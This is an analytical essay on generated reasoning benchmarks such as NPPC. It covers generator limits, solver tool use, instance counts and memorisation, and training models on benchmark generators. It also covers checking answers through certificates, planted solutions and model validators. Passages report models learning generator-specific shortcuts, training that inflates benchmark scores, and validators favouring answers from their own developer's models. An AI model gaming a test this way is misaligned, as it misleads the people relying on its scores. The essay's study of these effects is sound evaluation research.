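Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove a more general limit, which applies to yes-or-no questions. No polynomial-time program can generate every instance of an NP-complete problem with its correct "yes" or "no" label, assuming that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which "no" answers have short certificates. Most theorists believe this assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

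The proof relies on the generator's random digits. If a generator produces an instance labelled "no", anyone who has the digits can rerun it and get the same instance and label, which confirms that the answer is "no". The digits are therefore a short certificate for that answer. If the generator could produce every "no" instance, all of them would have short certificates, and NP would equal coNP.

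For the same reason, the instances a generator does produce form an easier problem than the original, since both answers now have certificates. Yehuda and colleagues show that the difference in difficulty can be extreme. They construct an artificial NP-hard problem for which the label of a large instance from any efficient generator can nearly always be read from its first digit.

They also ran an experiment on a problem from database theory, in which a small neural network had to decide whether the results of one query would always be among the results of another, whatever the database contained. The researchers labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, a program that can take exponential time. They then produced 99 variants of each pair by making small changes that preserve the answer, such as merging two variables. After training on 15 million examples, the network scored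 94.2% on 500,000 new pairs from the same process.

The network's accuracy was lower on two test sets that the researchers labelled directly with a solver. The first contained all 537 million pairs in which each query has two conditions. A program that always answered "no" would score above 90% on this set. The network did even worse on the second set, which contained 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in one query and eight in the other, balanced between "yes" and "no" like the training data. These were the largest queries in the range, which may explain part of that drop. Since size can't explain the drop on the small queries, the network had probably learned to recognise traces of the method that generated its data.

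The theorem applies only partly to a benchmark like NPPC, which asks for solutions and contains only "yes" instances. Yehuda and colleagues note that it is an open question whether every problem in NP has an efficient generator that can produce all of its "yes" instances. 3SAT does have one. The generator picks a random assignment and then adds only clauses that the assignment satisfies. It can produce every formula that has a solution, because any solution of that formula could have been the assignment it picked.

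A model also can't earn points on NPPC by recognising a label, but the experiment's warning about similarity still applies. A model that scores well on planted formulas may have learned a method, such as counting, that works because a solution was planted, and it may do much worse on formulas from other sources.

A generator that can produce every solvable instance may still produce the interesting ones too rarely to be useful. Karg and colleagues study generators that must produce solvable and unsolvable instances about as often as they occur in practice, and supply a solution for each solvable one. Such a generator, even one allowed to mislabel a few solvable instances, can exist for NP-complete problems only if a large hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, which most theorists consider unlikely. Planting is quick partly because the problems it produces don't have to resemble natural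 ones.

### Models that can run solvers

Yang and colleagues accept that tools would raise scores on NPPC, but they don't expect tools to make the benchmark useless, because no tool is fast on every instance. They add that the model would still have to break the problem down and call the right tool.

This defends NP-complete problems in general, but it barely applies to the sizes that NPPC publishes. At the top level of the bandwidth problem, where every model scored 8% or less, the graph has eight nodes, and an ordinary computer can try all 40,320 orderings of them in about a second. The largest travelling salesman problems have 40 cities, and a model only has to find a tour within a given length. In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 cities largely by hand. NPPC's 3SAT formulas are so loosely constrained that one simple rule nearly always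 solves them, as calculated earlier.

The operators can raise the levels, as Yang and colleagues intend, but that alone may not make the problems hard enough. The hardest published subset sum problems have 600 numbers, none above 2,000. Their total can't exceed 1.2 million, so a program can keep a record of which totals it can reach and finish in at most 720 million simple steps. With ten times as many numbers, it would need about a hundred times as many steps, which is polynomial growth. Subset sum is NP-complete only because the numbers can have many digits. If a generator lengthens the list but keeps the numbers below 2,000, the problems never become hard in this sense, and if it adds too many digits, the method of Lagarias and Odlyzko can solve them. The hard instances lie between the two, where the number of digits grows along with the list.

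Yang and colleagues decided against using traditional solvers such as Z3 to set the difficulty levels, arguing that problems that are hard for a solver may be easy for a language model, and vice versa. That argument is reasonable for models that work in text alone. But if a model can call Z3 and write a problem down correctly, any problem that is easy for Z3 is also easy for the model. A version of NPPC for models with tools would therefore need new difficulty levels, and its designers would have to use solvers to set them.

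Studies from 2026 measured how far models get when they write programs to solve such problems. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 combinatorial problems, including scheduling, packing and puzzles, with 4,577 instances in total. The model wrote one program for each problem, and the program had 256 seconds to solve each instance. In one version of the test, the model wrote the whole search itself in Python. In the others, it described the problem to Google's OR-Tools solver in either Python or MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language.

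| Model | Python alone | Python with OR-Tools | MiniZinc with OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 71.6% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% | 43.9% | 30.0% |

Calling the solver from Python raised every model's score, though none came close to 100%. With Python and OR-Tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs gave no usable answer within the time limit on 18.4% of the instances and a wrong answer on another 10.0%. The solver searches correctly, so most of the wrong answers must come from programs that misstated the problem rather than from hard instances. The two stronger models scored 17 or 18 points lower when they used the same solver with MiniZinc instead of Python, which was also lower than they scored with no solver.

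When Wang and colleagues asked the models to make their programs efficient as well as correct, the programs typically ran only 3% to 12% faster. DeepSeek-V3.2's score with Python and OR-Tools fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. The models sometimes replaced a complete search with an approximate one, or added limits that excluded the correct answer. These results support Yang and colleagues' claim that using tools well takes skill. They also mean that the test mostly measures skill at describing problems to a solver, not the step-by-step reasoning that NPPC was meant to measure.

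*FrontierOR* (2026) uses problems much larger than solvers can easily handle. Its 180 tasks come from research papers on problems such as routing and energy planning, and the largest have about 100 million variables. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had an hour for each of the 900 large instances. In 471, it found a solution but couldn't show that it was the best possible. A model's program succeeds if its solution is at most 1% worse than Gurobi's and takes no longer to find. Claude Fable 5 scored 39%, the highest of twelve models, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22% and Llama 4 Maverick 4%.

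Claude Fable 5 scored higher on the 50 hardest tasks, at 51%, than on the full set. Its programs found good solutions less often on the hardest tasks, but Gurobi usually ran for the whole hour, so its solutions were easier to match in less time. Harder problems can therefore raise scores when a benchmark measures success against a solver.

The score also depended on how many attempts the model had. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9% on the hard tasks when it had to write a program in one go. In the best of three systems for repeated revision, GPT-5.6 Sol agents started from the best one-shot programs and tested up to 20 new versions on one instance of each task. Success on instances they had not seen rose from 51% to 78%. For models with tools, a difficulty level therefore has a fixed meaning only if the benchmark also sets the time, the software and the number of attempts.

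As far as anyone knows, the premise that software can't solve everything holds. But once every model uses the same solver, harder instances mainly test the solver. If it can't finish an instance within the time limit, all the models that rely on it fail that instance.

### When every model fails

A standard model of test results shows how quickly a question loses its value as it becomes too hard. Let a be a model's ability and b a question's difficulty, and suppose that the chance of a correct answer is

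p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This equals 50% when a = b. The slope of the curve, which is the amount p rises for a small increase in ability, is p(1 − p). If two models differ in ability by a small amount δ, their success rates therefore differ by about δp(1 − p). Over N questions, the variance of a model's measured success rate is p(1 − p)/N. The square of the difference, divided by this variance, is

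Nδ²p(1 − p)

This ratio measures how clearly the difference stands out from chance. For it to stay constant as p changes, N has to be proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)).

| Success rate | p(1 − p) | Questions needed, compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 |

NPPC uses 90 instances per level. At a success rate of 1%, it would need about 2,270 instances to distinguish two models as well as 90 do at 50%. The figures depend on the shape of the assumed curve, but any curve that flattens at both ends gives the same general result. The assumed curve also gives a definite form to the φ in Esposito and Zhang's formula, and this φ peaks where a question's difficulty matches the models' ability.

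On NPPC's 3SAT problems at level 3, GPT-4o-mini scored 17%, DeepSeek-R1-32B 32%, the older DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4o 43% and QwQ-32B 56%. From level 8 on, all five scored zero. A model with a true success rate of 3% would still have about a 6% chance of failing all 90 instances, so these zeros don't establish that the five are equally bad. Level 8 was more useful than level 3 for testing DeepSeek-R1, which solved 99% at level 3 and 64% at level 8. A benchmark that compares weak and strong models therefore needs several levels, and each level will be uninformative for some of the models.

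A test that every model fails is useless for comparing them, even though it is unsaturated. For example, a test could ask models to factor products of two random 300-digit primes. The problems would be easy to generate, practically unlimited in number and easy to check, but every model would probably score zero for years. The first model to succeed might well jump from 0% to 100%, because a method that factors one such number would probably factor the others.

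A theoretically hard generator can therefore make a poor benchmark. If an invulnerable generator has α close to 1, every fast solver fails on its problems almost every time, at least at some sizes, and at those sizes it produces a floor effect. A benchmark needs problems that today's best models solve about half the time, and a way to make them slightly harder later. The theorems about NP-complete problems don't guarantee that such a middle range exists.

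Solvers can make the middle range narrow. Suppose the time a program needs doubles with every 20 variables added. If one model's program is ten times faster than another's, it can handle only about 66 more variables in the same time. If the levels are 200 variables apart, both models may pass one level and fail the next, which would hide the large difference between their programs. Smaller steps would reveal it, but only if the designers know roughly where the limit lies.

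Yang and colleagues were aware of the problem and ran trials with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o partly to avoid settings at which every model would score 0% or 100%. Someone will have to repeat those trials with each new generation of models and whenever the models get better software.

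## Scaling over instance: what fresh problems prevent and what they do not

Setting new difficulty levels takes work, but a generator can then produce new problems at each level with almost no further work. Yang and colleagues write that this supply of problems prevents models from memorising specific ones during training, and that the evaluation then "truly measures the reasoning capabilities of LLMs". Counting the possible problems shows that the first claim is right for most of NPPC's levels and wrong for a few. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a developer can train a model on the generator's output without seeing a test question.

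### Counting the supply

The risk of memorisation depends on M, the number of different instances that a generator can produce at one level. Yang and colleagues base their argument on the exponential growth of the solution space, but the number of candidate answers has little to do with memorisation.

Vertex cover at level 1 has 4 nodes and a cover of 2. Four nodes form six pairs, and each pair may or may not have an edge, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible graphs. The graph with all six edges needs a cover of three nodes, and NPPC guarantees that every instance has a solution, which leaves at most 63. Yang and colleagues drew 90 instances per level, so at least 27 were repeats. If all 63 graphs are equally likely, 90 draws produce about 48 different ones on average, and fewer if some graphs are likelier than others. Many of the 63 also differ only in how the nodes are numbered, and there are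 only ten if the numbering is ignored.

A 3SAT problem at level 1 has 5 variables and 5 clauses. There are ten ways to choose three variables out of five and eight ways to negate them, which makes 80 possible clauses and about 24 million sets of five different clauses. Every one of these formulas has a solution, because each clause rules out an eighth of the assignments and five clauses rule out at most five eighths. But renaming the variables (120 ways) or swapping any of them with their negations (32 ways) leaves a formula's structure unchanged. Up to 3,840 formulas can therefore share the same structure, and there may be as few as about 6,300 different structures.

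The published settings allow the following numbers of instances. A generator that never produces some of them has a smaller supply.

| Problem and level | Size | Possible instances | Different after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition, level 1 | 2 numbers, none above 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graph 3-colourability, level 1 | 5 nodes, 8 edges | 15 | 1 |
| Vertex cover, level 1 | 4 nodes, cover of 2 | 63 | 10 |
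| Vertex cover, level 2 | 8 nodes, cover of 3 | under 15 million | at most 1,280 |
| Bandwidth, level 10 | 8 nodes, neighbours at most 2 places apart | at most 165 million | at most 4,160 |
| 3SAT, level 1 | 5 variables, 5 clauses | 24 million | at least 6,261 |
| 3SAT, level 2 | 15 variables, 15 clauses | about 2 × 10⁴¹ | at least 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Vertex cover, level 10 | 40 nodes, cover of 20 | at least 10¹⁷⁷ | at least 10¹²⁹ |
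| 3SAT, level 10 | 80 variables, 80 clauses | about 10³⁴⁶ | at least 10²⁰³ |

The partition problem is to split some positive whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. At its first level, the only possible numbers are 1 and 1. In graph colouring, five nodes have ten possible edges, so a graph with eight is missing two. If the two missing edges share a node, the other four nodes are all joined to one another and need four colours. The missing edges must therefore be separate, and all 15 graphs that meet this condition differ only in how their nodes are numbered.

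Bandwidth is the exception among the top levels. A solution puts the eight nodes in a row with neighbours at most two places apart, and only 13 pairs of places are that close. That allows 2¹³ = 8,192 sets of edges, or 4,160 once mirror images are counted together. No model scored above 8% at this level, but one that had memorised those graphs and could recognise them under any numbering would score 100%. At the first level of bandwidth, the graphs have three nodes and the same limit of two places, so every order is correct, which helps to explain how GPT-4o-mini did so well there.

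If all M instances are equally likely, the chance that a test question also appears among n others drawn separately is

1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

For two tests of 90 questions each, this is in effect the collision rate that Chen and colleagues define. It is about 76% at the first vertex cover level and 0.0004% at the first 3SAT level. They also propose repeat trials, the number of new tests needed before every question from an old test has come up again. With 90 questions per test, that is three or four tests at the first vertex cover level and more than a million at the first 3SAT level.

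The formula also gives the risk of contamination when n is the number of generated problems in a model's training data. A million random training instances would include all of the first vertex cover level and about 4% of the first 3SAT level. At the second 3SAT level, the chance that any of 90 test questions was among the million would be about 1 in 10³³.

These collisions barely affect NPPC's published averages. o3-mini averaged 82% at level 1, so memorizing every answer at that level would add 18 points there, or less than two points to the average across all ten levels. But the counts show that the number of distinct problems a generator can produce depends on its settings. Stojanovski and colleagues state that Reasoning Gym ensures "that no two generated instances are identical", yet in one of their experiments the model starts by spelling three-letter words backwards, and there are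 only 17,576 strings of three letters.

### New numbers in an old question

Fresh instances make memorised answers useless, but memorised methods and shortcuts can still work on them. In the GSM8K problem about two schools, a model might memorise the answer, 150, or it might memorise the steps, which amount to adding a quarter to the size of the first class, and so be able to answer for any number of students. A model trained on one generator might also learn shortcuts that suit that generator's problems. For example, a model that learned the simple rule that solves nearly all of NPPC's 3SAT formulas would do well on new formulas from NPPC but badly on formulas near the hard ratio of clauses to variables.

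Researchers have checked whether models were remembering answers by changing the names and numbers in well-known questions. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper from Apple, did this with GSM8K and found that every model tested did worse when only the numbers changed. This suggests that part of the models' original scores came from familiarity with the published questions.

Such a decline is hard to interpret unless the new versions are as hard as the old ones, because either memorisation of the old questions or the difficulty of the new ones could have caused it. If the first school in the example has 1,736 students instead of 120, the answer is 2,170, and the arithmetic leaves more room for slips. Chen and colleagues ask for stable complexity for this reason. The template also needs a rule that the number be divisible by eight, or the second school will have a fractional number of students in each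 class.

A model that remembers the steps will pass a test that changes only the numbers, so catching it requires changing something else. The Apple team also added a sentence that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. P2NPCBench disguises familiar problems as stories to catch models that rely on recognising a standard description.

NPPC changes the data in each question but not the wording. Every prompt gives the problem's name and standard definition, so a model trained on text about vertex cover can immediately recall methods for solving it. Reasoning Gym has separate settings for a problem's difficulty, structure and style. The style settings change variable names, number formats and the framing of the question.

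### A generator is also a training environment

A developer can train a model on NPPC's problems with little more than the prompt template, generators and verifiers that the benchmark already supplies. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) defines a training environment as exactly these three parts. The usual training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, doesn't require anyone to write out solutions. The model attempts a generated problem several times, the verifier marks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes answers like the successful ones more likely.

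Popular versions of the method compare a model's attempts at the same problem with one another, so they learn nothing when all the attempts succeed or all of them fail. If the model has a success rate of p and makes k attempts, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

With eight attempts, this probability is 99% when p is 50% and only 8% when p is 1%. Training therefore works best on problems of medium difficulty, which also best separate models in a benchmark. A generator with well-chosen difficulty levels is useful for both training and benchmarking.

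Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments by hand, including sorting, Sudoku, integration and several NP-complete problems. The model can't run code and has to work everything out in text. It starts each environment at difficulty level 0, and when it solves at least 90% of the problems at its current top level, the program adds a harder level, with no upper limit. Once the range gets too wide, the program drops the easiest level. When the researchers instead trained a model on a fixed range of easy problems, it mastered them and then stopped learning.

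To test how much carries over to other problems, Zeng and colleagues held out 50 environments and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Accuracy on the 50 unseen environments rose with the number of training environments for every model. Since one environment can generate unlimited problems, the models trained on a single environment did worse for lack of variety rather than lack of fresh problems.

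Training on all 400 also improved scores on tests from other sources. Zeng and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose earlier training had stopped producing gains. Its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original training data raised the average by 0.49 points and took more than three times as much computing.

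Stojanovski and colleagues trained small models on parts of Reasoning Gym and found that the gains transferred unevenly to other tasks. Training Qwen2.5-3B on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. But training it on algebra or games slightly lowered its score on visual grid puzzles. When the researchers trained on mathematical tasks and tested on MATH, Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. Both gained half a point on GSM8K, which is less than the standard error of either score. The benefit evidently depends on the model as well as the training problems.

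### From SAT to mathematics

Training a model on generated problems of a single type can greatly raise its scores on that type. In *SATURN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small models only on solvable SAT formulas. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started on formulas with five variables and five clauses, the size of NPPC's first 3SAT level. Its success rate at that size rose from 36.7% to 70.3%.

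That gain is less impressive because a random assignment satisfies a formula of this size about half the time. The untrained model did worse than guessing, perhaps because it often failed to give a complete answer in the required format. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to give one. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had more convincing results. It started with formulas of 13 clauses, which a random assignment satisfies less than a fifth of the time, and improved from 53.9% to 89.5%.

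Both models also improved on ten harder levels that were not part of their training. The smaller model solved 24.2% of those problems at least once in three tries, up from 10.1%, and the larger model solved 64.2%, up from 36.1%. In the NPHardEval experiment described earlier, by contrast, training on levels 1 to 10 did not help with larger shortest-path problems. This may be because the SATURN models could try out their own solutions during training, whereas the NPHardEval models only saw questions with answers. On outside tests, mostly of mathematics and programming, the two SATURN models gained 4.9 and 1.8 points.

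*NP-Engine* reports the largest gain and shows the clearest sign of practice for the test. It pairs ten NP-hard tasks, such as finding a short route or a large clique, with generators, verifiers and conventional programs that find good solutions. After training on 5,000 examples, a version of Qwen2.5-7B gave valid answers to 93.1% of the test problems, up from 29.6%. The figure for OpenAI's much stronger o3 was 91.5%.

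A valid answer to these problems can still be a poor one, such as a route that visits every city but is much longer than necessary. *NP-Engine* also measures quality by comparing each answer with the conventional program's solution and counting invalid answers as zero. The trained model scored 46.6 on this measure, and o3 scored 76.9. Dividing a model's quality score by its success rate gives the average quality of its valid answers.

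| Model | Valid answers | Quality, invalid answers as zero | Quality of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 29.6% | 14.6 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 93.1% | 46.6 | 50% |
| o3 | 91.5% | 76.9 | 84% |

The model had learned to give valid answers far more often, but the average valid answer was hardly any better. This comparison is slightly unfair to the trained model, because its valid answers now include answers to problems it could not handle before. The only clear improvement in quality was on subset selection, the group of tasks that includes subset sum, where quality rose from 57% to 84%.

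The scoring during training probably explains the pattern. The model lost 1.5 points for an invalid answer and earned between 0 and 1 for a valid one, depending on its quality. Moving from an invalid answer to a barely valid one therefore raised the score more than moving from a barely valid answer to the best possible one. *NP-Engine* also reports better results on outside tests of logic, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, and reports that training on more kinds of task increases this transfer.

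Two other projects report similar benefits. *SynLogic* (2025) generates problems for 35 logic tasks, and a model trained on them scored 6 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark. Mixing these problems with mathematics and programming problems made training in those subjects more efficient. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) used generated problems to train models to work with solvers such as Z3, and the models improved on logic tasks like and unlike the training problems. Developers can therefore train models for a generated benchmark even when it allows tools.

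### Learning a skill or practising for the test

Training on a generator isn't necessarily cheating, because the model sees no test questions, and someone who has done thousands of Sudokus really is better at Sudoku. If the problems matter in practice, as they must to meet the coverage requirement, being good at them is valuable in itself. Yang and colleagues view training on NP-complete problems positively and cite several projects that use them to improve general reasoning.

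The score can mislead when people treat it as a measure of general reasoning. Training on SAT raised the larger SATURN model's score by 35.6 points on SAT problems of its starting size, but by only 1.8 points on outside tests. If two models were equally good at mathematics and programming but only one had practised on a benchmark's generator, a 36-point gap on that benchmark would suggest a large difference in ability that hardly exists elsewhere. *NP-Engine*'s success rates likewise do not show that a model with 7 billion parameters reasons better than o3, even though every test problem may have been new to it.

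A model may also learn a skill that works only on the kind of instance the generator produces, as happened to the neural network that Yehuda and colleagues trained on database queries. Chen and colleagues warn of "in-distribution contamination" from public rule-generated data. Close variants of test questions also count as contamination, and when training and test problems come from the same generator at the same level, almost every training problem is a close variant of a test question.

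The evidence for real learning is strongest when the test problems come from a different source than the training problems. Habits that suit only one generator can't explain the gains on Zeng and colleagues' 50 unseen environments, on MATH and on programming tests. These gains are mostly modest, but they show that practice on artificial problems can teach something more general. The experiments used small models, however, so they are weak evidence of how much the largest current models would gain. Many developers also keep their training data secret, so leaderboard readers can't tell which models have practised on such problems.

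### Keeping some generators back

Yang and colleagues discourage training that narrowly targets NPPC. Like canary strings, their advice relies on developers' goodwill. A benchmark's operators could instead keep some generators private and compare each model's scores on public and private problem types. A model that had only practised the public types should do much worse on the private ones, after allowing for differences in difficulty.

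Zeng and colleagues' 50 held-out environments show how such a test works and one of its weaknesses. The researchers chose them at random from a collection that one team had built, so some may closely resemble the training environments. A model may also already be familiar with a private problem type. Textbooks list hundreds of NP-complete problems, and a developer can write generators for many of them without knowing which ones a benchmark uses. Once the operators have tested a model through its developer's servers, the developer has the prompts and can imitate the hidden generator.

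New types of problem also take much more work to create than new instances. Zeng and colleagues tried using leading models to write environments, but the models struggled to produce unambiguous questions, valid and varied problems, and verifiers that could handle unexpected answers. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so writing generators has probably become easier. But this helps developers as much as benchmark operators, because developers can use the same models to write more training environments.

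The operators give up less if they keep only the difficulty parameters secret. They could publish NPPC's 3SAT generator, for example, but not the number of clauses they intend to use. A model that had practised only on loosely constrained formulas would do badly on tightly constrained ones. This works only against developers who train on a narrow range of settings, and they can get around it by varying every parameter. An adaptive program like RLVE's also keeps raising the difficulty whether or not the developers know the test's settings. Secret settings, like secret seeds, make it harder for outsiders to check a result.

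Operators could also test the same problem with instances from a different source. For 3SAT, they could compare a model's score on NPPC's formulas with its score on formulas of the same size and clause ratio from another generator or a practical task, such as checking a circuit design. A large gap would suggest the model had adapted to NPPC's generator. If the scores were similar, the model would probably have learned something about 3SAT itself, though perhaps nothing about vertex cover.

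## Scaling over oversight: checking answers to problems of any difficulty

New problems are only useful if the answers can be checked. Testing one model on NPPC produces 10,800 answers. Checking them by hand would take 180 hours at one minute each, and a minute would be far too short at the higher difficulty levels. If checking an answer took as much work as finding it, operators could not make the problems harder than they could solve themselves.

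### A tour of 1,000 cities

Suppose a model has to find a tour that visits 1,000 cities and returns to the start in no more than 30,000 km. There are about 2 × 10²⁵⁶⁴ possible tours, and no known method is sure to find a short enough one quickly. Checking a proposed tour takes about 1,000 additions, one for each leg. With 2,000 cities, checking takes about 2,000 additions, while the number of possible tours rises to about 10⁵⁷³².

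The verifier also has to confirm that the answer is a tour. Yang and colleagues list four checks for this problem. The answer must contain the right number of cities, every number in it must refer to a city in the problem, each city must appear exactly once, and the total length must be within the limit. If cities could repeat, a model could meet almost any limit by going back and forth between two neighbouring cities.

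A tour is a certificate that a short enough route exists, but there is no known short certificate that a tour is the shortest. In 2006, a program called Concorde found a tour of 85,900 points on a microchip and proved it was the shortest, using more than 136 years of processor time. Checking whether that tour is within a length limit takes 85,900 additions. Problems with no solution also lack a known short certificate, and NPPC excludes them.

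Other tasks have no certificate. A program can check that a travel plan stays within its budget and that no two meetings overlap, but not whether the plan is sensible. It can check even less in an essay.

This requirement takes its name from "scalable oversight", an area of AI safety research that deals with tasks whose answers are hard to check. One proposal is for two models to argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that flaws are easier to spot once an opponent has pointed them out. Yang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using problems whose answers are always easy to check, so NPPC is not evidence that people could supervise a model that writes research plans. Benchmark designers who want to include tasks that are harder to check need a substitute for the certificate, and the substitutes differ greatly in how often they are wrong.

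### Answers settled in advance

The most reliable substitute is to compute the answer while generating the question. DyVal, the benchmark of linked calculations, can work out the final value from the same graph it turns into a question. The verifier then only has to compare two numbers, however large the graph is. This works if the generator has no bugs and each question has exactly one right answer. In the number puzzle, a verifier that compared answers with the planted solution would wrongly reject "3 and 26".

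A generator can prevent this by proving that each puzzle has only one answer. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) does this for logic puzzles hidden in sets of invented documents, such as letters and receipts. The model often gets no question, so it has to notice the puzzle, solve it, and take the action that a rule in the documents requires, such as registering or holding a shipment.

The generator first chooses the hidden facts and then derives clues that are true of them. It adds clues until only one set of facts fits, then removes any redundant clues. To prove that the solution is unique, it adds the condition that the intended solution is wrong, and a SAT solver must show that nothing satisfies both the clues and this condition. A second program checks the result by brute force, and the generator discards the puzzle if the results differ. The generator also confirms that removing any single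 clue would allow another solution.

This moves the heavy computation from marking to generation, where it is done only once per puzzle. But proving uniqueness means proving that no other solution exists, and there may be no short proof of that. The puzzles range from 8 variables at the easiest to 42 at the hardest. Even with only two possible values per variable, 42 variables have 4.4 trillion combinations. At some size, the generator will be unable to prove that its answers are unique, so this design has a limit that NPPC's does not.

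The proof also covers only the formal clues, but the model reads a prose version of them. A document in one of Eisner's examples contains the sentence "Nothing in the record states the consignment tag carried Juno's mark", which apparently encodes the clue that the tag did not carry the mark. A careful reader could take it to mean only that the records don't say whether it did, and would then be missing a clue that the solution depends on.

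If the generator can't determine the answer, a conventional solver may be able to. On the large planning problems in *FrontierOR*, however, the solver Gurobi often could not prove that its solution was the best. An unproved solution is a poor answer key, because a verifier that accepted only that solution would mark a better one wrong. But the solver may still have proved a useful bound. Suppose it has found a tour of 1,030 km and proved that no tour is shorter than 1,000 km. If a model then finds a tour of 1,010 km, that tour is shorter than the solver's and at most 1% longer than the shortest possible.

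### Problems that a model evolves

Generators written by people produce only the kinds of problem those people thought of. *BenchEvolver* (June 2026) has a language model turn old programming problems into harder ones. The model changes the working solution first, then writes a new problem statement and tests to match. The expected outputs come from running the new solution, which avoids the risk of posing a question that has no clear answer.

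One of the original problems gives a list of numbers and asks how many other lists have the same differences between neighbours and stay within certain bounds. Every such list adds the same constant to each number in the original, so a program only has to find the range of constants that fits all the bounds. The evolved version replaces subtraction with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. The values that work no longer form a single range, so the old method fails.

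To check a new problem, the system produces two more answers from the problem statement alone. One comes from a slow brute-force program, and the other is a model's direct prediction of the outputs for the sample inputs. If these disagree with the new solution, the system has three attempts to repair the problem before discarding it. Each model in a panel then tries the problem four times, and the system accepts the problem only if it is harder than the original.

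The researchers applied this method to LiveCodeBench problems that the models nearly always solved. It produced at least one accepted problem from 23 of 31 medium problems and 43 of 57 hard ones, for 90 new problems in total. After human review and a difficulty filter, 64 remained, and the researchers added 27 difficult originals to make a set of 91. Scores on this set ranged from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5. On the hard problems, the average score across eight models fell from 87.0% on the originals to 45.7% on the evolved versions.

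The automatic checks accepted some broken problems. In a separate experiment on LiveCodeBench, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the accepted problems and judged 89.9% to 97.7% of them valid, depending on which model had evolved them. With GPT-5.4-mini, it judged 97.7% valid for the full method and 79.3% when the model wrote the problem statement before the solution. The share was 86.2% when the system kept no record of earlier attempts, so starting from the solution explains only part of the improvement.

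Choosing problems because models fail them makes such errors more common. Suppose that a share b of the candidates is broken, that models always fail the broken ones, and that a share h of the sound ones is hard enough to accept. The share of accepted problems that are broken is then

b / (b + (1 − b)h)

If 5% of the candidates are broken and 30% of the sound ones are hard enough, about 15% of the accepted problems are broken. The same effect helps explain why OpenAI found so many flaws in the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 kept failing. For the final set of 91, *BenchEvolver* guards against this by excluding evolved problems with an average success rate below 5%, which removes any that no model can pass.

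Agreement between the three answers is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the same model produces all three, it can misread the problem statement the same way each time. The brute-force program is too slow for large inputs, so it may miss mistakes that appear only on those. Scientific programming problems have no brute-force check. Instead, a model writes up to three solutions from the statement, and the best must pass at least half of the tests. A problem can therefore pass this check even if no independent solution passes all its tests.

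### Questions that nobody has answered

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Most are about mathematics or science, but some are about history or ask for the title of a half-remembered novel. The questions have no answer key, so language models acting as validators screen the proposed answers, and people check the ones that pass. The strictest validators look for factual and logical errors, try to guess the question from the answer alone, and repeat each check several times.

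To find out how often validators are wrong, the researchers tested them on answers to 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. About 65 of those answers were correct. The published rates imply the following counts.

| Validator | Answers passed | Correct among those passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked once | 445 | 59 (13%) | 21.6% |
| o3, asked five times, all must agree | 34 | 9 (26%) | 83.8% |
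| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, several stages, both must agree | 40 | 16 (40%) | 85.4% |
| A program that rejects everything | 0 | none | 87.0% |

Accuracy is misleading here because a validator that rejected every answer would score highest. Nie and colleagues care more about precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, since people have to check whatever passes. The best validator reached 40% precision but rejected 49 of the 65 correct answers. More rounds of checking did not reliably help. When o3 went from three rounds to five, its precision fell from 31% to 26%, and it passed fewer of the correct answers.

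Even if a validator's error rates stay the same, its precision gets worse as the questions get harder. Let t be the share of answers that are correct, r the share of correct answers that the validator passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

precision = rt / (rt + f(1 − t))

For the best validator in the table, r is about 25% and f about 5.5%. Its precision is 40% when 13% of the answers are correct, but would fall to 12% if 3% were correct and to 4% if 1% were. A validator that works well on today's questions may therefore be nearly useless on much harder ones, unless it improves as the questions get harder. A verifier that checks a certificate properly has f = 0, so every answer it passes is correct at any level of difficulty.

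The results on the unsolved questions fit this pattern. Answers to 144 of the 500 questions passed the validator. People checked the answers to 91 of those questions and found correct answers to only ten (11%). Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the validator had missed.

A leaderboard based on validators alone could also put the wrong model first. Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions* lists 88 GPT-5 answers that passed validation, the most of any model, but people have confirmed none of them. For o3 Pro, it lists 75 that passed, four of which people have confirmed. Since people have not checked every answer, this doesn't prove that o3 Pro did better. In the tests with an answer key, however, four of the five models ranked first under at least one validator. Validators also tended to overrate answers from models made by their own developer.

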